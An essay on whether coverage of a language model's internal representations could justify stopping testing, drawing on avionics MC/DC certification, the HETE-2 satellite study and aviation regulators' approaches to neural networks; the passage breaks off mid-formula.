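# Whether internal-representation coverage could serve as a stopping criterion for language model testing

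## Test coverage, stopping rules and the argument to be tested

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Test coverage measures how much of the program those runs reached, for instance by counting the lines they executed. Programmers have used such measures since the 1960s, mostly to find what their tests have missed. In some industries, including avionics, a test campaign must also meet a coverage requirement before it can end.

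Developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, also have to decide when to stop testing. Line coverage doesn't help because a model runs nearly the same code for every prompt. A handful of prompts would cover almost all of it. The numbers the model computes on the way to its answer do differ from prompt to prompt, and researchers have proposed measuring coverage of those instead. The question is whether this measure, internal-representation coverage, could ever justify saying that developers have tested a model enough.

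### Tests, oracles and units

A test case is one input on which testers run the program, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. To judge whether the outputs are correct, testers need a test oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A formal specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle. Many systems have neither, so a person has to read the output and decide whether it is correct.

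Here is a five-line program that splits a restaurant bill:

```
1  read total, people
2  share = total / people
3  if share > 100:
4      print "large bill"
5  print share
```

Take each line as a coverage unit, meaning one item that tests can exercise or miss. A test with a total of 60 and 3 people gives a share of 20, so lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 run and line 4 does not. The coverage level is 4 out of 5, or 80%. A further test with a total of 900 and 3 people reaches line 4 and brings the level to 100%. The general formula is

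coverage level = units exercised at least once ÷ all units

and it stays the same whatever the units are. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international certification body for testers, applies it to statements, to branches and to the states of a system. Avionics has a more demanding variant, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which looks at the separate conditions inside each logical decision. All measures whose units are parts of the implementation, and not of the requirements, come under the name structural coverage.

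The appeal of the ratio is easy to see: no test can reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. The converse does not hold. Both tests of the bill program ran line 2, and neither tried a party of zero people, on which line 2 crashes. (ISTQB uses division by zero as its own example of a fault that full statement coverage can miss.)

The ratio also doesn't account for the oracle, which checks whether outputs are correct. Zhu, Hall and May point out in their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, that testers must check outputs for correctness but that the coverage measurement does not depend on the result of that check. A suite can therefore reach 100% without anyone reading an output. Pezzè and Young (2007) rule this out in their textbook by defining a suite as satisfying a coverage criterion only if every test passes and at least one test meets each obligation the criterion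 imposes.

### What there is to count inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It adds its prediction to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. For every token, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Any measure of internal-representation coverage is calculated from these activations.

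The most direct choice of unit is the neuron, a single position in one of those lists. A line of code either ran or did not run, whereas a neuron always has some value, so somebody has to decide which values count as exercise. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, put this decision into a general formula:

coverage(f, D) = Σ φ(f(u, D)) ÷ |U|

Here f is the model, D is the test suite, and the sum runs over every unit u in the set U. The term f(u, D) stands for the values that the unit took during the tests, and φ turns those values into a score. In the classic version, φ gives 1 if the highest value reached a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. For the same tests and model, lowering t usually raises the coverage level and never reduces it. A unit may also be a group of neurons, within one layer or across several. Neuron coverage dates from 2017, and ISTQB's *Standard Glossary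 of Terms used in Software Testing Release Notes* (2022) listed the term as a new keyword.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model seems to store several patterns in the same positions at once, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these patterns by rewriting the model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, a pattern that researchers take to stand for one concept. The dictionary in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) has 82,944 features, of which 64 may be active at a time. If no feature were repeated, 1,296 sets of activations would be enough to exercise the whole dictionary once. Real text uses common features repeatedly, so the actual number is far larger.

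A third option is to count directions. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the activations that a small set of harmful prompts produces in one layer and extracts the main directions along which those activations vary. It then measures how far each new prompt's activations lie along each direction. This reduces a very large number of neurons to a short list of directions chosen for their relevance to safety. The list depends on which harmful prompts are in the initial set.

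### Three uses of a coverage figure

People who report coverage may be doing any of three things with it, and the literature often runs them together.

One use of coverage is finding gaps. A coverage tool lists the units that no test has reached, and a tester writes tests for them. *Less is Enough* (2026), which is about generating diverse data, applies the same idea to features. It sets a threshold above which a feature counts as active, then defines a set of missing features. For this purpose, the list of what is missing matters much more than the coverage percentage.

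Researchers also frequently use coverage to compare test suites, often to find out which of several test-generation techniques is better, as Gligoric, Groce and colleagues note in *Guidelines for Coverage-Based Comparisons of Non-Adequate Test Suites*. Wei and colleagues use their safety directions in much the same way, to rate suites of harmful prompts and to decide which tests to run first.

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, describes an adequacy criterion as a set of rules for determining whether testers have done enough testing. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this kind of stopping rule from a measurement. Both take a program, a specification and a test set, but a stopping rule returns true or false, while a measurement returns a number between 0 and 1. Testers can turn any measurement M into a stopping rule by choosing a level r and stopping once M is at least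 r. This works as well for r = 0.01 as for r = 0.99, so it doesn't help them decide which r is enough.

The three uses of coverage need different amounts of support. A list of gaps can be useful even if coverage has no known relation to failure rates. Comparing test suites by coverage only makes sense if suites with higher coverage are better, at least on average. Deciding to stop testing based on a coverage figure requires believing that whatever the tests left out is unlikely to cause serious harm.

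In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart looked for criteria so strong that a program which passed an adequate test set would contain no errors. According to Zhu and colleagues, other researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion meets the pair's requirements, and the field turned to approximations that testers could use.

### Why testing has to stop, and on what grounds

Nobody can test everything except in trivial cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Even a modest sample is expensive. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) gives the example of a suite with 200 tasks, 1,000 items per task and 5 repetitions per item, which requires a million calls for a single model.

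Testing of ordinary software commonly ends when time or money runs out, or when the tests stop failing. Glenford Myers criticised both rules in his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (the passage is available as O'Reilly's *Test Completion Criteria*). A team can satisfy "stop when the scheduled time expires" by doing nothing until the deadline. "Stop when all the tests run without finding errors" ignores how good the tests are. Myers also thought this second rule was harmful because people work towards the goal they have, so testers will drift towards tests that are unlikely to find errors.

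The ISTQB syllabus is more lenient than Myers about stopping when time runs out. It accepts an exhausted budget as a valid reason to end testing, provided that the stakeholders have reviewed and accepted the risk of releasing without further testing. Much of the difference arises because Myers was asking what shows that testing was good, while the syllabus covers who may accept the remaining risk. Stakeholders still need some estimate of that risk before they accept it, and they cannot get one from the fact that a deadline has passed.

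Statistical precision is a better reason to stop. Pilditch's method keeps sampling a model's answers until the uncertainty interval around its score is narrower than a chosen width. In nine validation settings, this would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. The method establishes how well the evaluators know the model's score on the items they have, but not whether important items are missing, which coverage is supposed to help with.

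A stopping rule based on coverage can take three forms. The simplest is to stop testing when coverage reaches a fixed level, such as 80%, 95% or 100%. How well this rule works depends on the level chosen.

A rule based on saturation needs no coverage target, because testers stop once adding tests no longer raises coverage. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, describe saturation as the point beyond which any change in coverage is negligible. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for testing driving software in simulated worlds, combines flat coverage with several other conditions for stopping. Over a recent window of runs, coverage must have grown by less than a set tolerance, and newly discovered kinds of failure must have stayed below a second tolerance. The estimate of the failure probability must also be precise enough,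 simulator artefacts must be rare, and no required category may have an unresolved gap.

The most laborious form of the rule requires testers to go through every uncovered unit and either write a test that reaches it or explain why none is needed. It addresses a problem that Walkinshaw and colleagues describe. If a suite stops at 80% coverage, either the other 20% can never run or the suite is incomplete, and testers can't tell which from the percentage alone. For example, if line 3 of the bill program read "if share > 100 and share < 50", line 4 could never run, and coverage could not exceed 80%.

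Features raise the same dilemma, because some that don't activate may be rare and others may be effectively dead. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), a reference set of prompts activated more than 99% of the features in several dictionaries built on a model's earliest layer. Coverage was lower in dictionaries for deeper layers at comparable sample sizes. Testers would also have far more to explain than with the bill program. At 80% coverage, that program has one uncovered line, while a dictionary of 82,944 features has about 16,600 uncovered features.

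### The argument in four premises

Testers eventually have to convince other people that their decision to stop testing is sound. In safety-critical industries, they usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case is not expected to show that the risk is zero. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) considers it unlikely that any test strategy will remove all uncertainty about a language model's behaviour, and sets the goal as reducing risk to an acceptable level and documenting what remains. The relevant quantity here is the residual risk, the probability that the next input triggers a failure that testing has not yet shown.

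For a coverage figure to support the claim "we have tested enough" in such a document, four things have to be true:

1. The model's internals divide into a fixed set of units, and developers can count them on the model they are going to deploy.
2. A dangerous behaviour that has not yet appeared would use units that no test has yet exercised.
3. A test that exercises such a unit would show the failure.
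4. Some coverage level, or saturation, corresponds to a tolerable residual risk.

Premise 1 supplies the denominator for coverage, the total number of items to cover. The bill program has five lines, and anyone would count the same number. For a language model, testers must choose whether to count neurons, features or directions, and then set thresholds or train a dictionary. These choices must stay fixed during testing, and the count must apply to the version that users will get.

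The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which links untouched units to places where undetected dangers might remain. A misprint in line 4 of the bill program fits the premise, because it stays hidden until line 4 runs. The crash with zero people does not fit, because it happens on a line that both tests had already run.

Premise 3 holds only if exercising the unit is enough to bring out the failure and the oracle recognises the failure when it occurs. The first condition would not be met if a fault in line 4 showed only when the total exceeded 1,000, because the bill of 900 would cover the line and the output would look fine. The second would not be met if the output was wrong but the person checking it did not know what the program should have printed.

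Premise 4 has to connect a coverage level, which is a share of units, to residual risk, which is a probability over the inputs that will arrive in use. Line 4 is a fifth of the bill program however often large bills arrive. A tester who stops at 80% coverage without running that line could therefore be taking a considerable risk if large bills arrive every evening, or almost none if they arrive once in ten years. Estimating the risk from the coverage level requires knowing how often real inputs reach the units that the tests missed, and how often something goes wrong when they do.

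## What code coverage does in avionics certification

The coverage rule for airliner software comes from DO-178B, a 1992 guidance document, and its 2011 successor, DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA publishes with its European counterpart. Neither document is law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, recognises DO-178C as one acceptable means of compliance, possibly among others, in its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which it still lists as active. A developer who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective that applies to the software, including coverage.

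How much coverage a developer needs depends on the software level, which reflects the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. A separate safety assessment assigns the level. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, sets out the coverage that goes with each:

| Software level | Coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|
| D | No structural coverage |
| C | Every statement has run at least once |
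| B | As for C, and every decision has come out both true and false |
| A (a malfunction could be catastrophic) | As for B, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) |

### Requirements first, coverage second

Test engineers first write tests for each requirement, including robustness tests that feed the software abnormal inputs, and check that no requirement lacks a test. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide for developers and certification staff, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) call coverage "a measure, not a method or a test". Holloway thinks people who say that Level A software needs "MC/DC testing" are either using the language very loosely or don't know what they are talking about.

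The order matters because a test written from the code tends to repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose the restaurant-bill program was required to flag shares above 200, but the programmer typed 100. An engineer who reads line 3 to find a test that reaches line 4 might choose a share of 150, see from the code that "large bill" should appear, and record a pass. An engineer working from the requirement would expect no message at 150 and would catch the error. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), DO-178C clarified that only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage.

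Testing from requirements can miss code that nobody asked for. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007) shows what the requirements specify and what the code does as two partly overlapping areas. Checking the tests against the requirements will generally find requirements that nobody implemented, which structural coverage generally misses. Structural coverage will generally find code that no requirement calls for, which the check against requirements generally misses. DO-178B therefore requires both analyses.

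According to the official clarification of DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, code counts as exercised only if it has run and somebody has compared its behaviour with the requirement it belongs to. This bears on premise 3, the claim that exercising a unit would show the failure, because the procedure supplies the oracle that the coverage ratio alone lacks.

### From statements to MC/DC

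Statement coverage is weak, and the NASA tutorial has a short demonstration, given here in the notation of the bill program:

```
1  if a > 1 and b = 0:
2      c = c / a
3  if c = 2 or b > 1:
4      c = c + 1
```

A single test that starts with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 4 runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line, the same test would still pass.

Decision coverage requires tests that make each "if" come out both true and false. This helps, but it can miss errors in the conditions that make up a decision. For the decision "A or B", one test with A true and B false and another with both false would meet the requirement, but their results would be the same if the programmer had left out B.

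MC/DC is meant to close that gap. Its definition rests on two terms. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator in it, such as "share > 100". A decision is an expression made of one or more conditions, joined by operators such as "and" and "or". Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, quote the DO-178B definition, which has four parts:

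- The tests have invoked every point of entry and exit in the program.
- Every condition in every decision has been both true and false.
- Every decision has come out both true and false.
- Each condition has independently affected the outcome of its decision. Testers show this by changing that condition alone, holding the others fixed, and observing that the outcome changes.

The requirement of independent effect determines the number of tests. For "A and B and C", the first test sets all three conditions to true, so the outcome is true. The second test makes only A false, which turns the outcome false. Since only A changed, this pair of tests shows A's effect. B and C each need one more test of the same kind, so a decision of this form with n conditions needs n + 1 tests. For "A or B or C", the first test sets all three conditions to false, and the count is the same.

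Trying every combination of n conditions would take 2^n tests. For three conditions, that is 8 tests, while MC/DC can be met with 4. For 36 conditions, it is about 69 billion tests, which would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC can be met with 37. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logic expressions in five Level A avionics units from 1995. Of roughly 20,000 expressions, two had 36 or more conditions and about 81% had only one. According to Holloway, the committee behind DO-178B wanted Level A developers to explore all logic fully, accepted that this was impractical, and settled on MC/DC as a compromise. MC/DC came from hardware logic testing, and three aircraft programmes had already tried it on software.

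### The exclusive-or example

The number of tests also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. Hayhurst and Veerhusen show this with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. When it is specified as a single operator, MC/DC requires three tests. The first sets both inputs to true, so the result is false. The other two each change one input to false, which makes the result true and shows that each input affects the result on its own.

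Now suppose the programmer built the function from simpler operators:

```
Z := (A or B) and not (A and B);
```

The table follows the intermediate values through the code. Tests 1 to 3 are the ones that satisfied the specification.

| Test | A | B | A or B | A and B | not (A and B) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | false | true | true |
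| 3 | false | true | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | false | false | true | false |

To check MC/DC, an engineer takes each operator in turn and counts only the tests in which that operator's result can affect Z.

The inner "and" needs a test in which both inputs are true and, for each input, a test in which only that input is false. Tests 1, 2 and 3 cover these cases. The "not" needs a true input and a false one, and the tests include both.

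The three tests don't fully cover the "or", which needs a test with both inputs false and two more tests, each with a different input true and the other false. Tests 2 and 3 provide the cases with one true input, but no test has both inputs false. Test 1 doesn't count towards covering the "or" because of what engineers call masking: the right-hand side is already false, so Z would be false whatever the "or" produced.

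The outer "and" also fails, because it needs a test in which only its left side, "A or B", is false, and that side is true in the first three tests. Test 4 fills both gaps. The suite now contains every combination of A and B, so for this code MC/DC amounts to exhaustive testing.

If the programmer had forgotten "A or B" and written only "not (A and B)", tests 1 to 3 would all have passed. The fourth test, with both inputs false, would have caught the error, because the faulty version gives true when the correct result is false.

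Two programs can thus compute the same function and need different tests. A coverage result applies only to the implementation that was tested, so rewriting the code can invalidate it even if the behaviour stays the same.

The official definition is also hard to apply to this example because A occurs twice in the code. DO-178B treats each occurrence as a separate condition, but a test cannot change one while holding the other fixed. Checking operator by operator avoids this problem. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* notes that the newer definition officially permits the masking approach, which certification authorities were already accepting in practice.

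### What the measurement is for

A companion document, DO-248A, gives three purposes for structural coverage analysis, which Hayhurst and Veerhusen quote. In slightly plainer words, they are:

1. to provide evidence that developers verified the code structure to the degree the software level requires;
2. to help demonstrate that the software contains no unintended functions;
3. to establish how thorough the requirements-based testing was.

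The purpose concerning unintended functions is closest to what a developer of language models would want from coverage. Requirements-based tests show that the intended functions work, and coverage shows that those tests reached all the code, so little code remains that could contain something unintended. DO-248A claims only "a greater level of confidence" from this. A stronger claim would not be justified, because the argument works only for unintended functions that have their own code. The bill program's crash with zero people has none, since it happens on a line that every test runs.

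Finding unexercised code is the start of the work, because developers then have to explain it. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible explanations and requires the project manager to act on each. Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools, pairs the same four with remedies:

| Why no test exercised the code | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A requirement covers it, but a test is missing | Add the test |
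| It does something essential, but a requirement is missing | Add the requirement and its tests |
| It is dead code, which no requirement explains and the software doesn't need | Remove it |
| It is deactivated code, meant only for certain other configurations | Show that such a configuration exists |

NASA is somewhat more lenient about the last two rows. Leaving dead or deactivated code untested may be acceptable, although the manager may want to make sure it can't run by accident.

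This resolution step can expose faults that no test output has revealed. In another example from the NASA tutorial, the requirement is "A and (B xor C)" (xor means exclusive or), and the programmer has typed B instead of A. Four tests, which reviewers had accepted as adequate, all give the right output. But the faulty code gives false whenever B is false, whatever the xor produces. This masks the xor in two of the four tests, leaving it with two tests when it needs three. To fill the gap, an engineer goes back to the requirement and finds that when A is true, B is false and C is true, the result should be true, but the code gives false. The coverage gap prompted this comparison but did not itself identify the fault.

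### One exit condition among several

A program can achieve full MC/DC and still be wrong. Hayhurst and Veerhusen take the requirement "A and (B or C)" and misplace the brackets, giving "(A and B) or C". They list four tests that achieve MC/DC on both versions and produce identical outputs. The versions differ when A and B are false and C is true, but the four tests don't include that case.

MC/DC can also miss errors in numerical limits. If the requirement is to check whether x is at most 5,000, tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 500. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend tests just below, at and just above the boundary. These are good requirements-based tests, but MC/DC doesn't require them.

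Avionics developers can't stop testing based on coverage alone. Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) as an exit criterion for requirements-based testing, "or one aspect of the exit criteria". The tests must also cover the requirements and pass, and DO-178C adds objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the argument implicit in DO-178C as an assurance case, which is a safety case generalised to properties other than safety. The main argument for the lower levels rests on two claims, that the software requirements correctly refine what the larger system needs and that the executable code correctly implements those requirements. Structural coverage appears instead in an accompanying argument about how much confidence the evidence deserves, as part of verifying the verification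 results. Moving from Level B to Level A, which adds the MC/DC requirement, increases confidence in the main argument but doesn't otherwise change it.

Both arguments depend on a separate safety process, outside DO-178C, to find the hazards and turn them into requirements. If that process fails, developers who follow the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements, as Holloway and Graydon point out, and full coverage would not reveal the problem.

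Premise 4 needs a link between a coverage level and a tolerable residual risk, and avionics offers little support for one. Holloway looked for the official reasons behind the coverage levels and found that statement coverage for Level C was "deemed satisfactory" by the committee. None of the coverage levels is based on a failure probability. Hayhurst and colleagues write that statistical quality control works well for physical devices, but that nobody had found an equivalent for software, and that this contributed to the reliance on coverage. On their account, the industry adopted coverage partly because it could not estimate the risk directly.

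The safety record is the best evidence that the approach works. Holloway wrote in 2012, before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. But developers apply coverage together with all the other objectives, so we can't tell from the record how much coverage contributed.

### The HETE-2 satellite

MC/DC has had a reputation in the industry for being expensive and finding few errors. In a 1999 survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen report, more than 75% of respondents said the requirement was difficult to meet, and 74% called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. Companies seldom publish their test results, so almost no data supported the complaints.

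In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) studied the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. The software had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes, from tumbling after release to stable observation, and a software failure could have caused the loss of the satellite. Its requirements and safety issues were similar to those of aircraft software.

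Testing began with black-box tests, which testers derive from the specification without looking at the code. A simulator fed the software sun positions, magnetic fields and disturbances. These tests found many errors, including a threshold that was wrong by a factor of 1,000, a missing delay before a mode switch, and computations that lacked a required absolute value.

The coverage measurement then showed that most of the unexercised code handled errors. No test had put the software into an invalid mode, simulated a failed magnetometer, corrupted the sun sensor data, made the clock jump backwards, or reported an impossible bus voltage. The specification didn't mention several of these error checks, so no tests for them could be derived from it.

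The most important fault concerned the solar paddles. An early version of the software recorded them as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later switched to one bit per paddle, so four deployed paddles gave 15, but several places in the code still compared the value with 1. With all paddles deployed, the controller therefore used the figures for stowed paddles. Black-box tests had run this decision many times without anyone noticing, because the two sets of figures were so similar that the simulated satellite behaved almost normally. The coverage report showed that the branch for deployed paddles never ran.

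This case both supports and undermines the argument for coverage. An unexercised unit led engineers to a real fault, but the faulty comparison had been running all along without causing a visible failure, which premise 3 rules out.

Dupuy and Leveson then added tests to fill the gaps. Most of these showed the software to be correct, but some exposed further errors. When one sun sensor reported an error, the software discarded the data from all of them, which was sensible during a brief communication dropout but wrong if a sensor had failed permanently. An incorrect magnetometer selection crashed the program because the code handling that error used a pointer that had never been set. The analysis also revealed an unnecessary function for limiting magnetic torque, which another function already limited, and several unreachable limit checks, which the developers removed.

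Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study doesn't show what the team would have found by putting the same effort into more black-box tests, and Dupuy and Leveson call it one data point.

The evidence for MC/DC over plain decision coverage is weaker than the evidence for measuring coverage at all. Only 11% of the decisions in the software combined more than one condition, and for the rest the two criteria are identical. Testers found one problem only because MC/DC required them to test the second condition in an expression, and that problem would have caused no damage. Decision coverage could have found the paddle fault, although Dupuy and Leveson attribute this to luck, because the code happened to use an "or" rather than an "and".

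They also argue that although regulators require MC/DC for safety, the criterion has no connection to the system's safety requirements. It gives the same weight to a condition that guards against losing the satellite as to one that formats a log entry. Every added test in HETE-2 did concern an important feature, but the definition of MC/DC doesn't guarantee this for other programs.

### Why the method suits code

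This is possible partly because the units of ordinary code are discrete, so nobody has to choose a threshold. It is less obvious which units to count, because a compiler translates each line of source code into several machine instructions and sometimes adds branches that the programmer never wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement might reach 75% or less of the compiled ones. Chilenski and Kurtz compared coverage of the source code with coverage at two compiled stages and found that each was incomplete and none was better overall. For Level A, developers must separately verify any compiled code that they can't trace to the source. Many tools also insert probes to measure coverage, which can disturb the program, so engineers usually run the same tests on the unmodified version and compare the results.

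Engineers can also read the units. The coverage report identified the paddle decision rather than only giving a percentage, so a person could look at the comparison with 1, remember that the notation had changed, and know what was wrong and how to correct it.

DO-178C also expects developers to trace code back to requirements, so that an engineer who finds an unexercised branch can look up what it is for and what a correct result would be. Without this link, engineers could not tell which of the four explanations in the resolution step applied, such as a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that has no purpose.

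Finally, developers can delete code that no requirement explains. Removing a dead function leaves the rest of the program working as before, and engineers can confirm this by rerunning the tests. The unreachable limit checks in HETE-2 were deleted, so nobody had to devise a test for them or estimate how likely they were to cause harm.

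## Coverage of the model and coverage of the requirements

Every structural coverage measure counts units of what the developers built. If they forgot something, there is no unit for it, so a test suite can reach 100% coverage with the omission still in place. Testers call this a fault of omission. The restaurant-bill program has one because it doesn't check for a party of zero people.

Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, give an example in which the requirement is explicit. A function must average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary. If n is greater than m, it must return −1. Here is a version, in the notation of the bill program, whose author forgot the case of n greater than m:

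```
1  total = 0
2  for i from n to m:
3      total = total + i
4  return binary(round(total / (m - n + 1)))
```

With n = 1 and m = 5, or with n = 7 and m = 13, all four lines run and the answer is right. With n = 7 and m = 5, the loop never starts, so the function returns the initial total of 0 instead of −1. Only this third test exposes the fault, but it runs fewer lines than the other two, so someone choosing tests by statement coverage would discard it as redundant.

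A language model can have the same kind of fault. Suppose an agent that pays invoices should ask for confirmation when two suppliers have similar names, but never learned to in training. No neuron or feature represents the missing behavior. An ambiguous invoice still produces activations, but they may all belong to units for invoices, names and payments, which ordinary tests have already exercised. A sparse autoencoder doesn't help, since it learns its dictionary only from activations the model produces.

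The model could also have the right feature and fail to use it. A feature for "ask before acting" might be active in every test about deleting files, and so count as covered, but be inactive whenever money is involved. Either way, premise 2 fails, because the dangerous behaviour can occur even when the tests have exercised every unit it uses. A suite might include an ambiguous invoice, and someone reading the output closely would then spot the failure, but the coverage figure would not show that such a test was needed.

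In avionics, engineers write a test for each requirement before they measure coverage, so a test fails if the code omits a required check. It is much less clear what could take the place of these requirements for a general-purpose language model, which learned its behaviour from vast amounts of text and which people use for anything from tax returns to poetry.

### How aviation answered for neural networks

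Aviation regulators have already faced a smaller version of this problem, with neural networks that each do one narrow job. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) describe the regulators' progress so far. The three work for two helicopter makers and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace. They think testers can no longer use structural coverage to tell a good test suite from a bad one, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage.

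That holds if a neuron counts as exercised whenever it takes part in the calculation. A threshold would bring the figure below 100%, but someone would have to justify the threshold to a regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues also see a problem with traceability. People can't interpret a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so developers can't link them directly to requirements as they can lines of code.

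The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead introduces "learning assurance" in its March 2024 concept paper. This covers the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements, generalises (performs well on data it has not seen) and is robust (copes with all foreseeable conditions).

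Much of this rests on the operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the component has to work. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the domain might specify distances, light levels and weather. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, lay out the resulting process, which EASA developed with the Swiss company Daedalean:

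1. Engineers write the requirements for the component.
2. They collect and label datasets according to those requirements.
3. They train the network and evaluate it on test data kept apart from the training data.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as well.
5. In a separate verification step, they check that the data were complete and representative enough to match the requirements.

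The trace that used to run from requirements to code now runs from requirements to data, which makes some omissions visible. If the domain includes landings at dusk and the dataset has no pictures taken at dusk, the last step of the trace should reveal the gap. That step can't reveal the gap if nobody wrote dusk into the domain.

The approach also has an advantage for premise 4, the link between coverage and residual risk. Unlike the share of neurons exercised, test data that represent the domain give an error rate for the kind of input the system will receive in service.

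EASA will initially accept no machine-learning components at Levels A or B, the two most critical, if they were trained on labelled examples (supervised learning). If they were trained without labels (unsupervised learning), it will initially accept them only at Level D. EASA says that operational experience is limited and that methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels don't exist yet.

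### The cruise-level adviser

The best worked example comes from the United States, where the FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Collins Aerospace proposed a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company chose this function partly because little could go wrong. The function only advises the pilot, who always decides, and it is classed as Level D.

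Collins gave the FAA a white paper covering the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle novel certification questions case by case. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the network's assurance requirements were not reduced even though it was only part of a larger piece of software.

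This is a precedent, but it has limited bearing on coverage. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at Level D, so the project never had to find a substitute for it. The adviser is also an unusually easy case for a test oracle, because a conventional algorithm can do the same job. Engineers could in principle use that algorithm to check the adviser's answer for any input, whereas nobody has such an algorithm for a chatbot's replies.

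### The unfinished standard

A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, with supporting material due in mid-2027.

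The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and only up to Level C. The presentation does not mention structural coverage. It treats safety in machine learning as a matter of performance and acceptable error, with requirements set for the whole system. At Level C, DO-178C would require statement coverage, which is easy to reach in code that runs nearly the same instructions for every input. The committee has left out Levels A and B, where coverage becomes demanding.

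The FAA worries instead that the draft focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the FAA wants applicants to demonstrate: precision on the modelling data, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. Only data completeness resembles coverage, and it applies to inputs.

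*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is an FAA report published in June on work done between 2021 and 2024. Its abstract does not mention coverage either. The report's recommendations include new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring. One of the methods the project assessed was run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the system during operation and can switch to a safer fallback.

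None of this extends to language models. EASA's 2024 paper classes them as hybrid AI, which it does not yet cover. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists large language models among the emerging technologies that regulators and industry would discuss in September. The same paper defines assurance as evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain", which for a general-purpose model is more or less anything a person can type.

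### Counting requirements

If the units in the model can't reveal an omission, testers can apply the same coverage formula to requirements instead of lines or neurons. Tambon and colleagues do this for Python programs that a language model has written from a prompt. Their method doesn't test the behaviour of the language model itself.

A parser first splits the prompt into sentences that each state a requirement. For each test, the method asks a language model whether the test follows from the prompt and records how surprised the model is by the answer "yes" (the less probable the answer, the greater the surprise). It then repeats the question while artificially raising the model's attention to a single requirement, meaning the weight that this part of the text has in the calculation. The test covers the requirement if

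surprise with the requirement emphasised − surprise without emphasis < τ

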